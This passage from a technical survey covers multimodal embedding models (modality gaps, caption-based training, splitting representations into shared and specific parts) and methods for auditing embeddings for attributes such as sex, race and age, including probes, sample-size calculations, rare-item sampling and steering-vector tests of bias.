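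### Most pairs include text

Matched data are scarce for many pairs of modalities. *ImageBind* (2023), an early six-modality model, covered images, text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Its training data matched images with each of the other five modalities, which covered only 5 of the 15 possible pairs. The model could still classify sounds by comparing them with written labels, even though it had never trained on matched sound and text, because training had aligned both with images.

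An indirect link like this can be weak. If a picture has a cosine of 0.8 with its caption and 0.8 with its sound, the cosine between caption and sound can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28. If the first two cosines are 0.3, the third can be as low as −0.82.

Newer models more often use text as the link, which again covers 5 of 15 pairs. Meta went further in *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025), which describes training with ten pairwise objectives and generated captions for about 100 million audio-video pairs. Each clip has sound, video and text, so the collection covers three pairs of modalities and one triple.

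Most methods for finding concepts shared by two modalities need matched pairs. The penalty that Kaushik and colleagues used extends to six modalities in principle. For a concept with a strength of 1 in each modality, the penalty would be 6 if each modality had its own feature and √6 ≈ 2.45 if all six shared one. But this requires items that exist in all six forms, and using only pairs of text and one other modality encourages each modality to share features only with text.

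Matching separate dictionaries, as Lee and colleagues did, would require 15 tables of correlations, which would take up about a terabyte if each dictionary had 131,072 features. Ten of those tables would need matched data from two modalities other than text. The matches could also contradict one another. An image feature for dogs might match a text feature for dogs, which matches a sound feature for barking, which matches an image feature for open mouths.

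The constant part of the modality gap is easier to deal with, since the 15 gaps are just differences between six averages and need no matched pairs. But modalities also differ in how their numbers spread out and vary together. *e5-omni* (2026) argues that this mismatch distorts similarities, and corrects it partly by whitening:

x′ = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding in a batch and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Whitening gives every direction the same spread. A further penalty reduces the difference between the covariance of the queries and that of their correct matches. With these and other changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 64.4 to 66.4. But even if two modalities had identical covariances, their concepts might not match, because the direction for "dog" in one could be the direction for "cat" in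 the other.

### What captions leave out

Omni-Embed-Mini handles the shortage of matched data by generating it. Cholakkal and colleagues used a language model that accepts sound and images to write a detailed caption for each of 227,704 items. The frozen text model embedded each caption, and training moved the item's own embedding s towards the caption's embedding t. The loss includes 1 − s · t and a contrastive term that also uses the caption embeddings.

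Suppose two recordings both have the caption "a violin plays a slow melody", but one violin is slightly out of tune. Both recordings have the same target, so the loss 1 − s · t reaches zero for both only if the model gives them the same vector. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for preserving the difference in tuning, and somewhat favors removing it.

Caption quality had a large effect. Replacing the datasets' original captions with the detailed ones raised the average score for speech, other sounds, images and video from 23.8 to 30.8. Video rose from 4.7 to 18.8, while speech gained only 2.7 points, probably because the original transcripts already contained most of what people said. Cholakkal and colleagues acknowledge that complex sound textures, abstract visual patterns and fine timing may be poorly represented because they are hard to put into words. The captions also were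 not checked against the original sounds and pictures before training. One model generated them all, so any systematic error would affect the whole collection.

Some of what the captions omit may remain in the embeddings, because the model's image and sound encoders had already learned to represent it. Omni-Embed-Mini's added training never compared images with images, but the model still scored 53.9 on NIGHTS, a test of finding similar images, compared with 59.3 for its image encoder alone. *World Embedding Benchmark* (2026) tests for this kind of detail more directly by checking whether physical quantities can be recovered from video embeddings.

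Caption-based training also affects what a shared feature means. If an SAE finds one feature for dogs in photographs, recordings and text, the feature may exist because caption writers used the word "dog" for both the photographs and the recordings. Such a feature is useful for search, but it is weak evidence that pictures and sounds independently lead to the same concepts.

Freezing the text space helps with interpretation. An SAE trained on the original text model's embeddings would work just as well on text in Omni-Embed-Mini, and an analyst could try its labelled features on sounds and pictures. But the SAE would have no features for anything that matters only in sound. Elastic used a similar design for jina-embeddings-v5-omni, training only about 0.35% of the weights and leaving the text space unchanged.

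### Training all the modalities together

Alibaba's *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a model whose text space changes during training. Its developers start from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which already processes text, images, video and audio in one network, and train that network further on all four. They argue that adding audio to a finished image-text model forces sounds into a geometry that formed without them. *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* argues that models of this kind already align their modalities while learning to generate text, and that contrastive training only refines that alignment. If so, the pairs used in contrastive training can't fully explain where a shared concept came from.

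The training set for Ovis-Embedding has about 50 million pairs, which its developers call a placeholder estimate. The audio pairs still match sounds with categories, descriptions or transcripts, so the model learns what a sound means mainly from text. A contrastive loss doesn't require two violin recordings to have identical vectors, but it doesn't reward the model for telling them apart either. An image-text model checked the training videos' descriptions against sampled frames, so a description could pass even if it didn't fit the soundtrack.

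Synchronised sound and video could provide a signal that does not depend on words, such as the match between a hammer's movement and its sound. The model in *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) gives video frames and audio segments positions based on their timestamps and interleaves them, so that one network can relate sounds and images from the same moment.

Joint training can also let a model lower its loss without learning anything about content. If the right answer to a query is a picture and most of the wrong answers are sounds, the model can do this by separating pictures from sounds. Ovis-Embedding therefore draws each small batch in its second training stage from a single dataset, so the wrong answers resemble the right one in form.

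Letting the text model change has drawbacks too. When Cholakkal and colleagues allowed small updates to the text model in the 0.9-billion-parameter version of Omni-Embed-Mini, scores for the other modalities rose by 1.1 to 5.7 points, but the text score fell by 3.1. In a 2.3-billion-parameter version, every score fell, and the speech score dropped by 10.5 points.

Ovis-Embedding's four-modality model leads in all six task groups of the benchmark introduced in *MMEB-V3* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). But Cholakkal and colleagues note that no benchmark yet covers every pairing of query and collection modalities among the six that Omni-Embed-Mini accepts. A good search score also doesn't show whether two modalities encode a concept in the same direction.

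### Preferences and clusters

In a search for harbours across a mixed collection, a relevant photograph may score 0.45 and an irrelevant document 0.50, even though 0.45 might easily be the top score among photographs alone. Studies of the modality gap usually rank candidates of one modality, where a constant offset does not affect the order. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) finds that a preference inside the model for certain modalities, rather than the geometric gap itself, spoils mixed rankings. A training method called trident reduced this preference. But it also brought similarities within a modality closer to similarities across modalities, as closing the gap would, so similarity scores alone may not distinguish the two explanations.

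With six modalities, there are 36 combinations of query and candidate, and each could have its own bias. *World Embedding Benchmark* notes that recent tests show persistent modality bias, and that search between two modalities often works better in one direction than the other. So if an analyst counts how many of an item's neighbours are sounds, the count reflects the model's bias as well as the contents of the corpus.

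These preferences also appear inside models that answer questions. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) used probes to study which modality Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favours. In two-dimensional projections, examples from the three preference categories were completely mixed at layer 5, formed their clearest clusters at layer 24 and partly merged again at layer 28. The projections used the directions the probes had learned for separating the categories, so they show that information about preference is present but not how prominent it is within a layer.

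Overlapping clusters do not prove that modalities share concepts. *Omni-C* (Lau, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) trained one network on images, sounds and text without any matched pairs. The network learned to match two altered versions of each input. During training, a small extra network called a projection head processed the main network's output. With a separate head for each modality, a t-SNE plot showed three distinct clusters. With one head for all three, text and sound mixed.

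The training didn't indicate which sounds belonged with which texts, so the mixing isn't evidence of shared meaning. t-SNE is also an unreliable guide to how separate clusters are. Compared with separate heads, the shared head lowered the accuracy of linear probes on the main network's vectors from 63.6% to 58.7% for images, while the differences for sound and text were less than one percentage point.

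Lau and colleagues then trained linear layers on matched data to connect the modalities. The resulting model chose the right written label for 13.8% of images on average and 4.5% of sounds. Two separate networks aligned in the same way scored 12.2% and 4.4%. So processing several modalities in one network did not produce much shared meaning by itself.

### Separating shared and specific information

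A direct approach is to split each embedding into a part that both modalities share and a part that belongs to one of them. Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026) do this in *MultiLoReFT*, which leaves two existing embedding models unchanged and learns a small adjustment to their vectors. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the adjusted embeddings of a matching pair, the parts are

shared: R_sΦ₁ and R_sΦ₂

specific: R₁Φ₁ and R₂Φ₂

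The matrix R_s is the same for both modalities, while R₁ and R₂ each serve one. The method needs matching pairs but no labels.

Suppose the inputs are an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a magnetic resonance image (MRI) of the same heart. Both may contain information about the heart's size. If both specific parts contained that information, they would be statistically dependent, and the training loss penalises such dependence. The loss also penalises dependence between the shared and specific parts, and overlap between their directions.

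Another term in the loss prevents useful information from disappearing. The method has to identify the original ECG embedding within a batch by combining the ECG's specific part with the shared part from the MRI. An electrical detail stored only in the ECG's shared part would be missing from this combination, so training moves it to the specific part. The method also removes directions that contribute little, so an analyst doesn't have to fix the size of each part in advance.

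Matching pairs are often scarce in medicine, and Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their method with this in mind. One of their tests used only 1,000 of the 30,000 items in a captioned image collection. But the method handles only two embedding models, and the number of parts to learn grows quickly with more modalities because each combination needs its own. Two modalities require three parts (one shared and two specific), three require seven, and six require 63. Learning the part shared only by speech, other sounds and video would need examples available in all three forms, and evidence that the other modalities lack that information.

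Some information belongs to neither kind of part because it comes from the combination of modalities. For example, cheerful words in a flat voice may signal sarcasm, although the words and the voice would each suggest something else alone. An analysis that looks only at separate parts will miss this information.

### LatentVerse: hearts in two modalities

Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Verse*, built a tool that applies MultiLoReFT and then examines each part. LatentVerse runs as a web application or from the command line and has five diagnostics:

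| Diagnostic | What it asks | How it tests this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusterability | Do the vectors form compact, separate groups? | Compares distances within and between clusters, and clusters with known labels |
| Disentanglement | Does each property have its own coordinates? | Measures how much each coordinate reveals about a property |
| Expressiveness | Is the useful information concentrated in a few coordinates? | Removes up to half the coordinates, starting with those that vary most |
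| Predictability | How easily can a property be recovered? | Trains probes ranging from linear models to five-layer networks |
| Robustness | Does the structure survive noise? | Adds increasing amounts of random noise |

One of the disentanglement scores is the mutual information gap:

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H

I₁ and I₂ are the amounts of information about a property in the two most informative coordinates, and H is the total uncertainty about the property. Suppose a property y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the embedding is (y, 0). The first coordinate contains one bit of information about y and the second contains none, so the gap is 1. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives (0.71y, 0.71y). Each coordinate now contains one bit, so the gap is 0, although the rotation leaves every cosine unchanged.

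This is a problem for embeddings whose training depends only on cosines, because their axes are arbitrary. A low disentanglement score may mean only that the property's direction doesn't line up with a coordinate. The expressiveness test also depends on the axes. An ordinary linear probe can combine coordinates, so rotation affects it much less.

Alafrange and colleagues first used artificial data with known structure to test every diagnostic except robustness. Each dataset had 5,000 vectors of 64 numbers. When the vectors formed five clearly separate groups, a probe identified the group almost perfectly. When there was no structure, its accuracy was 22.8%, close to the 20% expected by chance. On another dataset, with ten labels, accuracy rose from 11% with a linear probe to 44% with a five-layer network, showing that the information was present but hard for a linear probe to extract.

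A two-modality simulation used six hidden variables, two shared by both modalities and two specific to each. After the split, the shared labels were concentrated in the shared part, and each modality's own labels were easiest to recover from its specific part. This is the right result, but the simulation drew the variables independently, which suits a method that penalises dependence. In real data, properties that two modalities share are often correlated with properties that only one captures.

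The real-data case also has only two modalities, ECGs and heart MRIs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The PQ interval, the time an electrical signal takes to pass through part of the heart, was much easier to predict from ECG embeddings than from MRI embeddings, even with simple probes. MRI embeddings appeared better for predicting pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Few people in the data had this condition, so a probe could be highly accurate by almost always predicting that it was absent. Alafrange and colleagues therefore relied on AUC, which such guesses do not raise.

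When the researchers split the embeddings, biological sex separated most clearly in the shared part. They expected this, because sex affects both the heart's electrical activity and shape. The result is plausible, but the training pushes information that both modalities contain into the shared part, and there is no ground truth to check the split against. An analyst should also check whether a probe can predict sex from the original ECG and MRI embeddings separately.

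The user study had three participants, two from genomics and proteomics and one from clinical machine learning. They liked having standard measures ready to use, but one said the reports "take some trust that the tool correctly generated the answers". All three gave a neutral rating, 3 out of 5, for tracing a finding back to individual samples. The developers then added a way to export results for each sample and an explanation of how each score was computed. A study with three participants can find problems with a design, but it can't show that the design leads to better conclusions.

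LatentVerse is also not ready for very large collections, as Alafrange and colleagues acknowledge. It computes its silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, on a 20% sample of any dataset with more than 5,000 items. For a billion embeddings, that sample would still contain about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

### A test with known answers

Six differently worded searches of preprints in December 2026 found no SAE analysis of a model with more than two modalities. The closest studies are narrower. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on about 250 million tokens from CosyVoice3, which turns text into speech. It labelled each feature using text, one-second sound clips or both, depending on where the feature activated. *From Latent to Engine Manifolds* (2024) studied ImageBind's embedding space but used only three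 of the model's six modalities (text, images and audio).

Before anyone could trust such an analysis of six modalities, they would need to test it on concepts whose correct sets are known. Researchers could create scenes, produce each one in all six forms, and then change one detail at a time. The speech version would be a spoken description, and the document would be a page with text and no pictures. For a scene with a barking dog, the correct sets might be:

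| Change | Text | Speech | Other sounds | Image | Video | Document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog becomes a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One bark becomes three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brown fur becomes black | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bark is slightly higher, but no description mentions it | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last row would test the effect of caption-based training. If a probe can detect the higher bark in the sound encoder's output but not in Omni-Embed-Mini's sound embeddings, the detail was lost on the way into the shared space. Probes should come first for every change, because the table lists what the inputs contain, and the embeddings may not preserve all of it. Without a probe, a detail that the embedding model dropped could be mistaken for one that the SAE missed.

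With 50 kinds of change, 200 pairs of scenes for each and six forms of every scene, the test would need 50 × 200 × 2 × 6 = 120,000 items, about half as many as Omni-Embed-Mini's training set. Subtracting the embeddings within each pair would give six directions for each change, one per modality, and 15 cosines between them. Of the 750 cosines across all changes, about 38 would pass a test with a 5% false positive rate even if no directions were related. Forms that can't show a given change provide a baseline, since their two versions should differ only by unrelated variation.

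The researchers could then run an SAE or a method like MultiLoReFT on the embeddings, without giving it information about the changes, and count how often the method assigned a concept to the correct set. Random guessing among the 63 sets would be right 1.6% of the time. They should use several image and voice generators and vary the wording of the descriptions, because otherwise a method might respond to patterns specific to one generator. A smaller set of real recordings and photographs would show whether the results hold outside artificial scenes.

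## What must an audit of a representation show?

An audit is a planned test of whether a representation contains, lacks or passes on a stated property. Suppose a company ranks job applicants by the embeddings of their CVs. An auditor would need different evidence for each of the claims that gender is present in the embeddings, that a simple probe can predict it from them, that the ranking uses it, or that it is absent.

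| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property is present | Some probe predicts it for new items better than controls do | Trusting a plot that shows no pattern |
| A simple probe can read it | A linear or nearest-neighbour probe predicts it | Assuming this because a neural network succeeded |
| A later system uses it | Changing the property changes the output, and an equally large unrelated change does not | Inferring use from presence |
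| The property is absent | Probes fail in a test large enough to find the smallest effect that matters | Reporting a failed probe without the size of the test |

How easily information can be read from an embedding matters because most systems built on embeddings are simple. A search system compares cosines, and many classifiers only compute a weighted sum. Information that only a neural network can extract may have little effect on either, but someone who steals the vectors can still train a network to extract it.

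### Training a probe and checking it

To build a probe, an auditor collects items with a known property, such as X-rays of patients whose sex is on record, and sets some aside for testing. A linear probe multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until women's X-rays tend to score higher than men's. The auditor scores the X-rays set aside and calculates the AUC, which is how often a woman's X-ray scores higher than a man's.

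Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, but luck can push a single result higher. With n₁ women and n₂ men in the test set, the standard deviation under guessing is

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)]

For 100 women and 100 men, the standard deviation of the AUC under chance is 0.041. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should therefore disregard any AUC below about 0.57.

Even a high AUC can mislead if one patient's X-rays fall in both the training set and the test set, because the probe may detect the patient's identity instead of the patient's sex. All of a patient's images should therefore be in the same set. Shuffling the labels among patients and repeating the whole procedure should bring the AUC back to about 0.5. If it doesn't, information has leaked between the two sets. Replacing the embeddings with random vectors is a similar check.

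Neither control shows whether the probe is using gender or a property correlated with it. If a hospital X-rayed most of its female patients on a newer machine and most of its male patients on an older one, the probe could predict gender from the type of machine. The auditor can compare men and women X-rayed on the same machine or, for text, use pairs of documents that differ only in gender.

Repeating the test on the same data can also create false confidence. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their whole procedure on pure noise. Treating five splits of one sample as five independent experiments raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%.

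### X-rays that show no pattern on a plot

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, studied six CLIP-style models trained on medical images and text. They plotted the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which draws points along the directions in which they vary most. When they coloured the points by patients' sex, race or age, no clear pattern appeared. They then trained three kinds of probe on the image embeddings. Each table cell gives the AUC for a nearest-neighbour probe, a linear probe and a small neural network, in that order.

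| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedCLIP | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.75 / 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.62 / 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.76 / 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.56 / 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.65 / 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.87 / 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.65 / 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.78 |
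| CXR-CLIP | 0.89 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.55 / 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.84 / 0.80 |

These attributes were not visible in the plots because the differences between groups were small and spread over many coordinates. Suppose men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations along each of 100 independent directions. Telling them apart from a plot of two of those directions gives an AUC of at most 0.58, while a probe that combines all 100 can reach 0.92.

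MedCLIP's embeddings clearly encode the patient's sex, but a linear probe could barely recover it. The results for race also depend on the probe. A small network could recover race with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80, but nearest-neighbour probes scored between 0.53 and 0.62, so a system that retrieves similar X-rays would sort them only weakly by race.

Sourget and colleagues caution that being able to predict a patient's sex, race or age from a model's embeddings doesn't prove that the model uses these attributes for diagnosis. CXR-CLIP's embeddings were among the best for predicting sex, yet the model detected disease barely better than chance (an average AUC of 0.54). MedCLIP was the best at detecting disease, and its accuracy differed more by age than by sex or race.

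The researchers found better evidence that the models use chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Five of the six models detected collapsed lungs better when a drain was already in place. This suggests that they partly detect the treatment instead of the disease, which is little help with untreated patients. But patients with drains may also have more obvious collapses. Digitally removing the drains from X-rays and retesting the models would distinguish between the two explanations.

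### Brain recordings and the choice of test

In the X-ray study, each probe had to name a category. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested whether embeddings of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, reveal the strength of the signal at each frequency. The score is

gain = correlation of true and predicted strengths − highest correlation from any control

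The main controls were random vectors and real embeddings shuffled among the recordings. If a probe reaches a correlation of 0.45 using real embeddings and 0.05 using shuffled ones, the gain is 0.40. The table shows the results for three EEG models on recordings from 20 people. For the last column, the probe was trained on 13 people and tested on the other 7.

| Model | Gain, same people | Gain, new people (95% interval) |
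| --- | --- | --- |
| BIOT | 0.75 | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.49) |
| LaBraM | 0.49 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) |
| EEGPT | 0.55 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.49) |

Much of the gain disappeared with new people, which shows why the split matters. The remaining gain was still well above zero, and it was also above zero on three other EEG datasets. The intervals come from five random splits of the same few people, so they provide little evidence about people in general.

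A probe on LaBraM's embeddings also predicted which of five sleep stages a new person was in. Its accuracy, averaged over the stages, was 51%, compared with about 21% for the controls.

The audit in Tai shows that embeddings can reveal attributes of an EEG signal. It leaves open whether they also reveal the raw signal, because Tai did not try to reconstruct it. The only check on the raw signal was for near-copies among neighbouring stretches of a recording, which could have made the probe's task too easy, and it found none.

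Different privacy tests gave different results for the same embeddings. An attacker who already had recordings from all 20 people could match a new BIOT embedding to the right person about 92% of the time. Adding heavy noise to the embeddings cut this to 26%, but the gain for signal strength was still 0.35. An auditor who tested only for identity might have approved the noisy embeddings for release.

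### How much data does a failed probe need?

A probe often fails because few of the items contain any evidence of the property. Hai and Li call the share of items that do contain such evidence the purity, α. If 30% of the sentences in an audit mention a person's gender, α is 0.3. The other quantity that matters is the separation s, which is the distance between the two groups' average embeddings in standard deviations, counting only the items with evidence. The best AUC that any probe can reach is then

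AUC = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula follows from picking one item at random from each group. With probability α², both items contain evidence, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). With probability 2α(1 − α), only one does, which makes the ranking harder. Otherwise neither does, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability 1/2.

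Hai and Li tested this on internal vectors from six language models, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of sentences did, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, close to the formula's limit of about 0.755. The models were the same in both tests, so a perfect score on sentences written for the test is weak evidence of how well a probe will work on ordinary text.

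To plan an audit, the auditor chooses the smallest separation worth finding, estimates the purity and calculates the number of test items:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / [3 × (AUC − 0.5)²]

For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. If 10% of the items contain evidence and the smallest separation of interest is 1, the best AUC is 0.527. The audit then needs 6.18 / (3 × 0.0275²), or about 2,700 test items, half from each group.

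| Share of items with evidence | Test items, subtle property (s = 1) | Test items, obvious property (very large s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 310 | 32 |
| 10% | 2,700 | 230 |
| 1% | 270,000 | 21,000 |

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect probe. In artificial data with known properties, real probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the purity the theory predicted, which is equivalent to four to six times as many items. The training items are additional. An auditor who averages over several splits instead of using one separate test set should also roughly double the number.

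With only 300 test items, a probe for a subtle property detectable in 10% of them would reach significance about one time in five. The probe would therefore probably fail whether or not the embeddings contained the property. Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as "underpowered", not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

The theory assumes that items without an explicit marker reveal nothing, which is often false. Hai and Li applied a probe trained on explicitly gendered sentences to sentences that mentioned an occupation but no gender. The probe separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor who counts only words such as "he" and "she" will therefore underestimate how much evidence of gender a corpus contains.

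Hai and Li advise against trying to fix a weak audit with a more complex probe. With 300 items, small neural networks typically did slightly worse than linear probes. In the X-ray study, a small network raised MedCLIP's AUC for sex from 0.59 to 0.94, but that study used several thousand images, and an X-ray of any patient can contain evidence of sex. A network can find patterns that a linear probe misses, provided it has enough data and the items contain the relevant evidence.

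A failed probe can't prove that information about a property is gone, since a better probe might find it. An auditor can claim at most that certain kinds of probe, with a stated amount of data, would probably have found any effect above a stated size. It also helps to compare the embeddings of inputs that differ only in that property. If the embeddings are identical, no probe can tell the inputs apart.

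### Finding one item in a million

To test a probe for a rare property, the auditor first needs examples of it. Suppose a corpus of a billion photographs contains 1,000 pictures of a rare orchid, or one per million. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If one photograph in a million shows an orchid, an auditor would need to sample about three million photographs for a 95% chance of finding at least one (log 0.05 / log 0.999999). One person looking at one photograph per second, eight hours a day, would take 104 days to view them and would probably find only a few orchids. Collecting 100 orchid photographs to test a probe would require sampling about 100 million.

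Failing to find something in a random sample is weak evidence that the corpus doesn't contain it. If a sample of n photographs contains no orchids, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that their share of the corpus is below about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is about 300 per million, so a corpus of one billion photographs could still contain about 300,000 of orchids.

Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 orchids are among the million photographs tagged as plants. They make up 0.09% of that group, so a random sample of about 3,300 tagged photographs has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the sample contains three, the estimate for the group is 3 × 1,000,000/3,300, or about 900. The other 100 orchids are scattered among 999 million photographs, and the same chance of finding one would require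 a random sample of about 30 million. Stratified sampling helps only if the auditor can guess which groups contain the property and samples them more heavily.

Search-guided sampling starts from a query or a known example and checks the nearest neighbours. If the top 2,000 results contain 400 orchids, the auditor can find enough to test a probe in about half an hour. But the auditor still won't know how many orchids the search missed. If it missed 600, the auditor would have to sample five million of the other photographs at random to have a 95% chance of finding one.

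| Method | Photographs to check for a 95% chance of one orchid | Can it estimate the total? | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3 million | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| Stratified | 3,300, if the auditor picks the right group | Yes, if every group gets a large enough sample | Orchids in lightly sampled groups |
| Search-guided | Very few, if the search works | No | Orchids that the model places far from the query |

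Searching with the embeddings under audit is also circular, because the search finds the orchids that the embedding model already places together. A probe tested on them will look better than it is. Finding examples through captions, file names or a second embedding model reduces this bias. The auditor can also hide known orchid pictures in the corpus and count how many the procedure finds, to estimate roughly how many other orchid pictures it misses. A dictionary of sparse autoencoder features is a poor starting point for such an audit because it may have no feature for a rare concept.

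### Does anything use the property?

To show that a system uses a property, an auditor must change the property and check whether the output changes. In the admissions study described earlier, Isley and colleagues did this by swapping names and pronouns in applications. An auditor can also change the embedding directly.

For a search that ranks items by dot product, the effect is easy to calculate. If v is a direction of length one that represents gender, moving an item's embedding x by a distance λ along v changes its score for a query q by

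(x + λv)·q − x·q = λ(v·q)

Suppose a search for "software engineer" has v·q = −0.04, where positive values of v mean female. Moving a CV by 0.5 towards female lowers its score by 0.02. If nine other CVs scored less than 0.02 below it, it drops nine places. If v·q is zero, moving along v has no effect on that search, however well a probe can read gender. (This ignores the small effect of rescaling the vector to length one afterwards.)

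Auditing more complicated systems requires an experiment. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied four models that answer questions about pictures. They generated pictures of people at work whose gender was not visible, and asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. For florists, the models answered "male" 82% to 88% of the time.

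To see what the models represented internally, the researchers used LatentLens to compare the vectors for patches of each picture with those of gendered words. In the middle layers, pictures of florists were closer to female words. Shuffling the gender labels of the words reduced the signal by 98%, and pictures without people scored close to zero. The results correlated moderately (0.52) with those of a separately trained probe.

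They then intervened on one of the models, Qwen2-VL. Removing a gender direction at a middle layer lowered the share of "female" answers from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Adding a female direction raised the average share across three occupations from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the share by only a few points, so the effect did not come only from general damage to the representation. They reported no such control for removing a direction, and the removal test used only 20 pictures per occupation.

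This shows that the model's answers depend on the gender direction, but not that a search system built on its vectors would depend on it too. In a small retrieval test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of the ambiguous pictures among pictures of people whose gender was clear. For florists and preschool teachers, 70% to 80% of the neighbours were women, and for construction workers almost none were.

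They call this result preliminary for two reasons. The vectors all point in similar directions, so their distances may not measure gender reliably even after a correction. The reference pictures also mixed gender with setting, because the women worked indoors in service jobs and the men did physical work outdoors. A picture of a florist may have matched the women because both were indoors. A better test would show both men and women in every setting.

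### An audit with steering vectors

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) turns this kind of intervention into a six-step audit of language models. In its main example, a bank uses a model to classify loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The auditor describes how the bank will use the model, states the requirement that the prediction must not depend on gender, and writes test profiles that do not mention gender. The auditor then finds a gender direction inside the model, moves each profile's vector along it, and compares the change in the prediction with a limit set in advance.

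If h is the vector for a profile at one layer, the steered vector is

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, and ρ is how far h already lies along that direction from a neutral point. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal the profile already has, and adding λv puts in a chosen amount. The researchers scaled v so that values of λ from −1 to 1 cover the range of gender signals the model normally produces. They ran each profile through the model at 11 values of λ and fitted a straight line to the outputs. If the predicted chance of bad credit is 30% at λ = −1, 35% at λ = 0 and 40% at λ = 1, the slope is 5 percentage points per unit of λ, and the model fails if the limit is 1 point.

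In this task, changing the stated gender altered Llama 3.1's predictions by less than 1 point, but steering gave a sensitivity of about 5 points. The researchers found a larger discrepancy when they asked models to convict or acquit a defendant from a single quotation. The table gives the effect of race on the conviction rate in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions of black defendants.

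| Model | Changing the dialect | Naming the race | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul 7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The last two columns use steering vectors from two collections of text. The effect always has the same direction in both columns, and Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering is therefore more robust than changing the wording. But for Saul the size of the effect differs fourfold, so under a fixed limit of, say, 10 points, the model would fail with one vector and pass with the other.

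In all four models, steering also contradicts the result of the test that names the defendant's race. Both results could be correct, because a model may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race and still respond to subtler signs of it. Steering shows that the output can depend on a direction, but not how far real documents would move along it. The direction may also include more than race, since one of the vectors came from texts in different dialects.

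Cyberey and colleagues offer some evidence that steering predicts real risks. When they gave the models texts with strong implicit signs of gender, the bias they measured from the outputs moved closer to the steering estimates. For a real decision, an auditor should run both kinds of test and investigate any disagreement.

### What an auditor can reach

Some of the most capable embedding models are available only through an online interface. *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* lists several, including Google's gemini-embedding-2, which maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one space. An auditor with this access can embed test items, train probes and compare edited pairs of inputs. Elaasar and Lopes trained text decoders on vectors from commercial interfaces.

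The cost of embedding is rarely an obstacle. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) estimates that embedding more than eight million short texts cost $88 with OpenAI's larger model and $68 with a Cohere model. At those prices, embedding three million short texts, the number needed to find a one-in-a-million property, would cost about $30, far less than checking them by hand.

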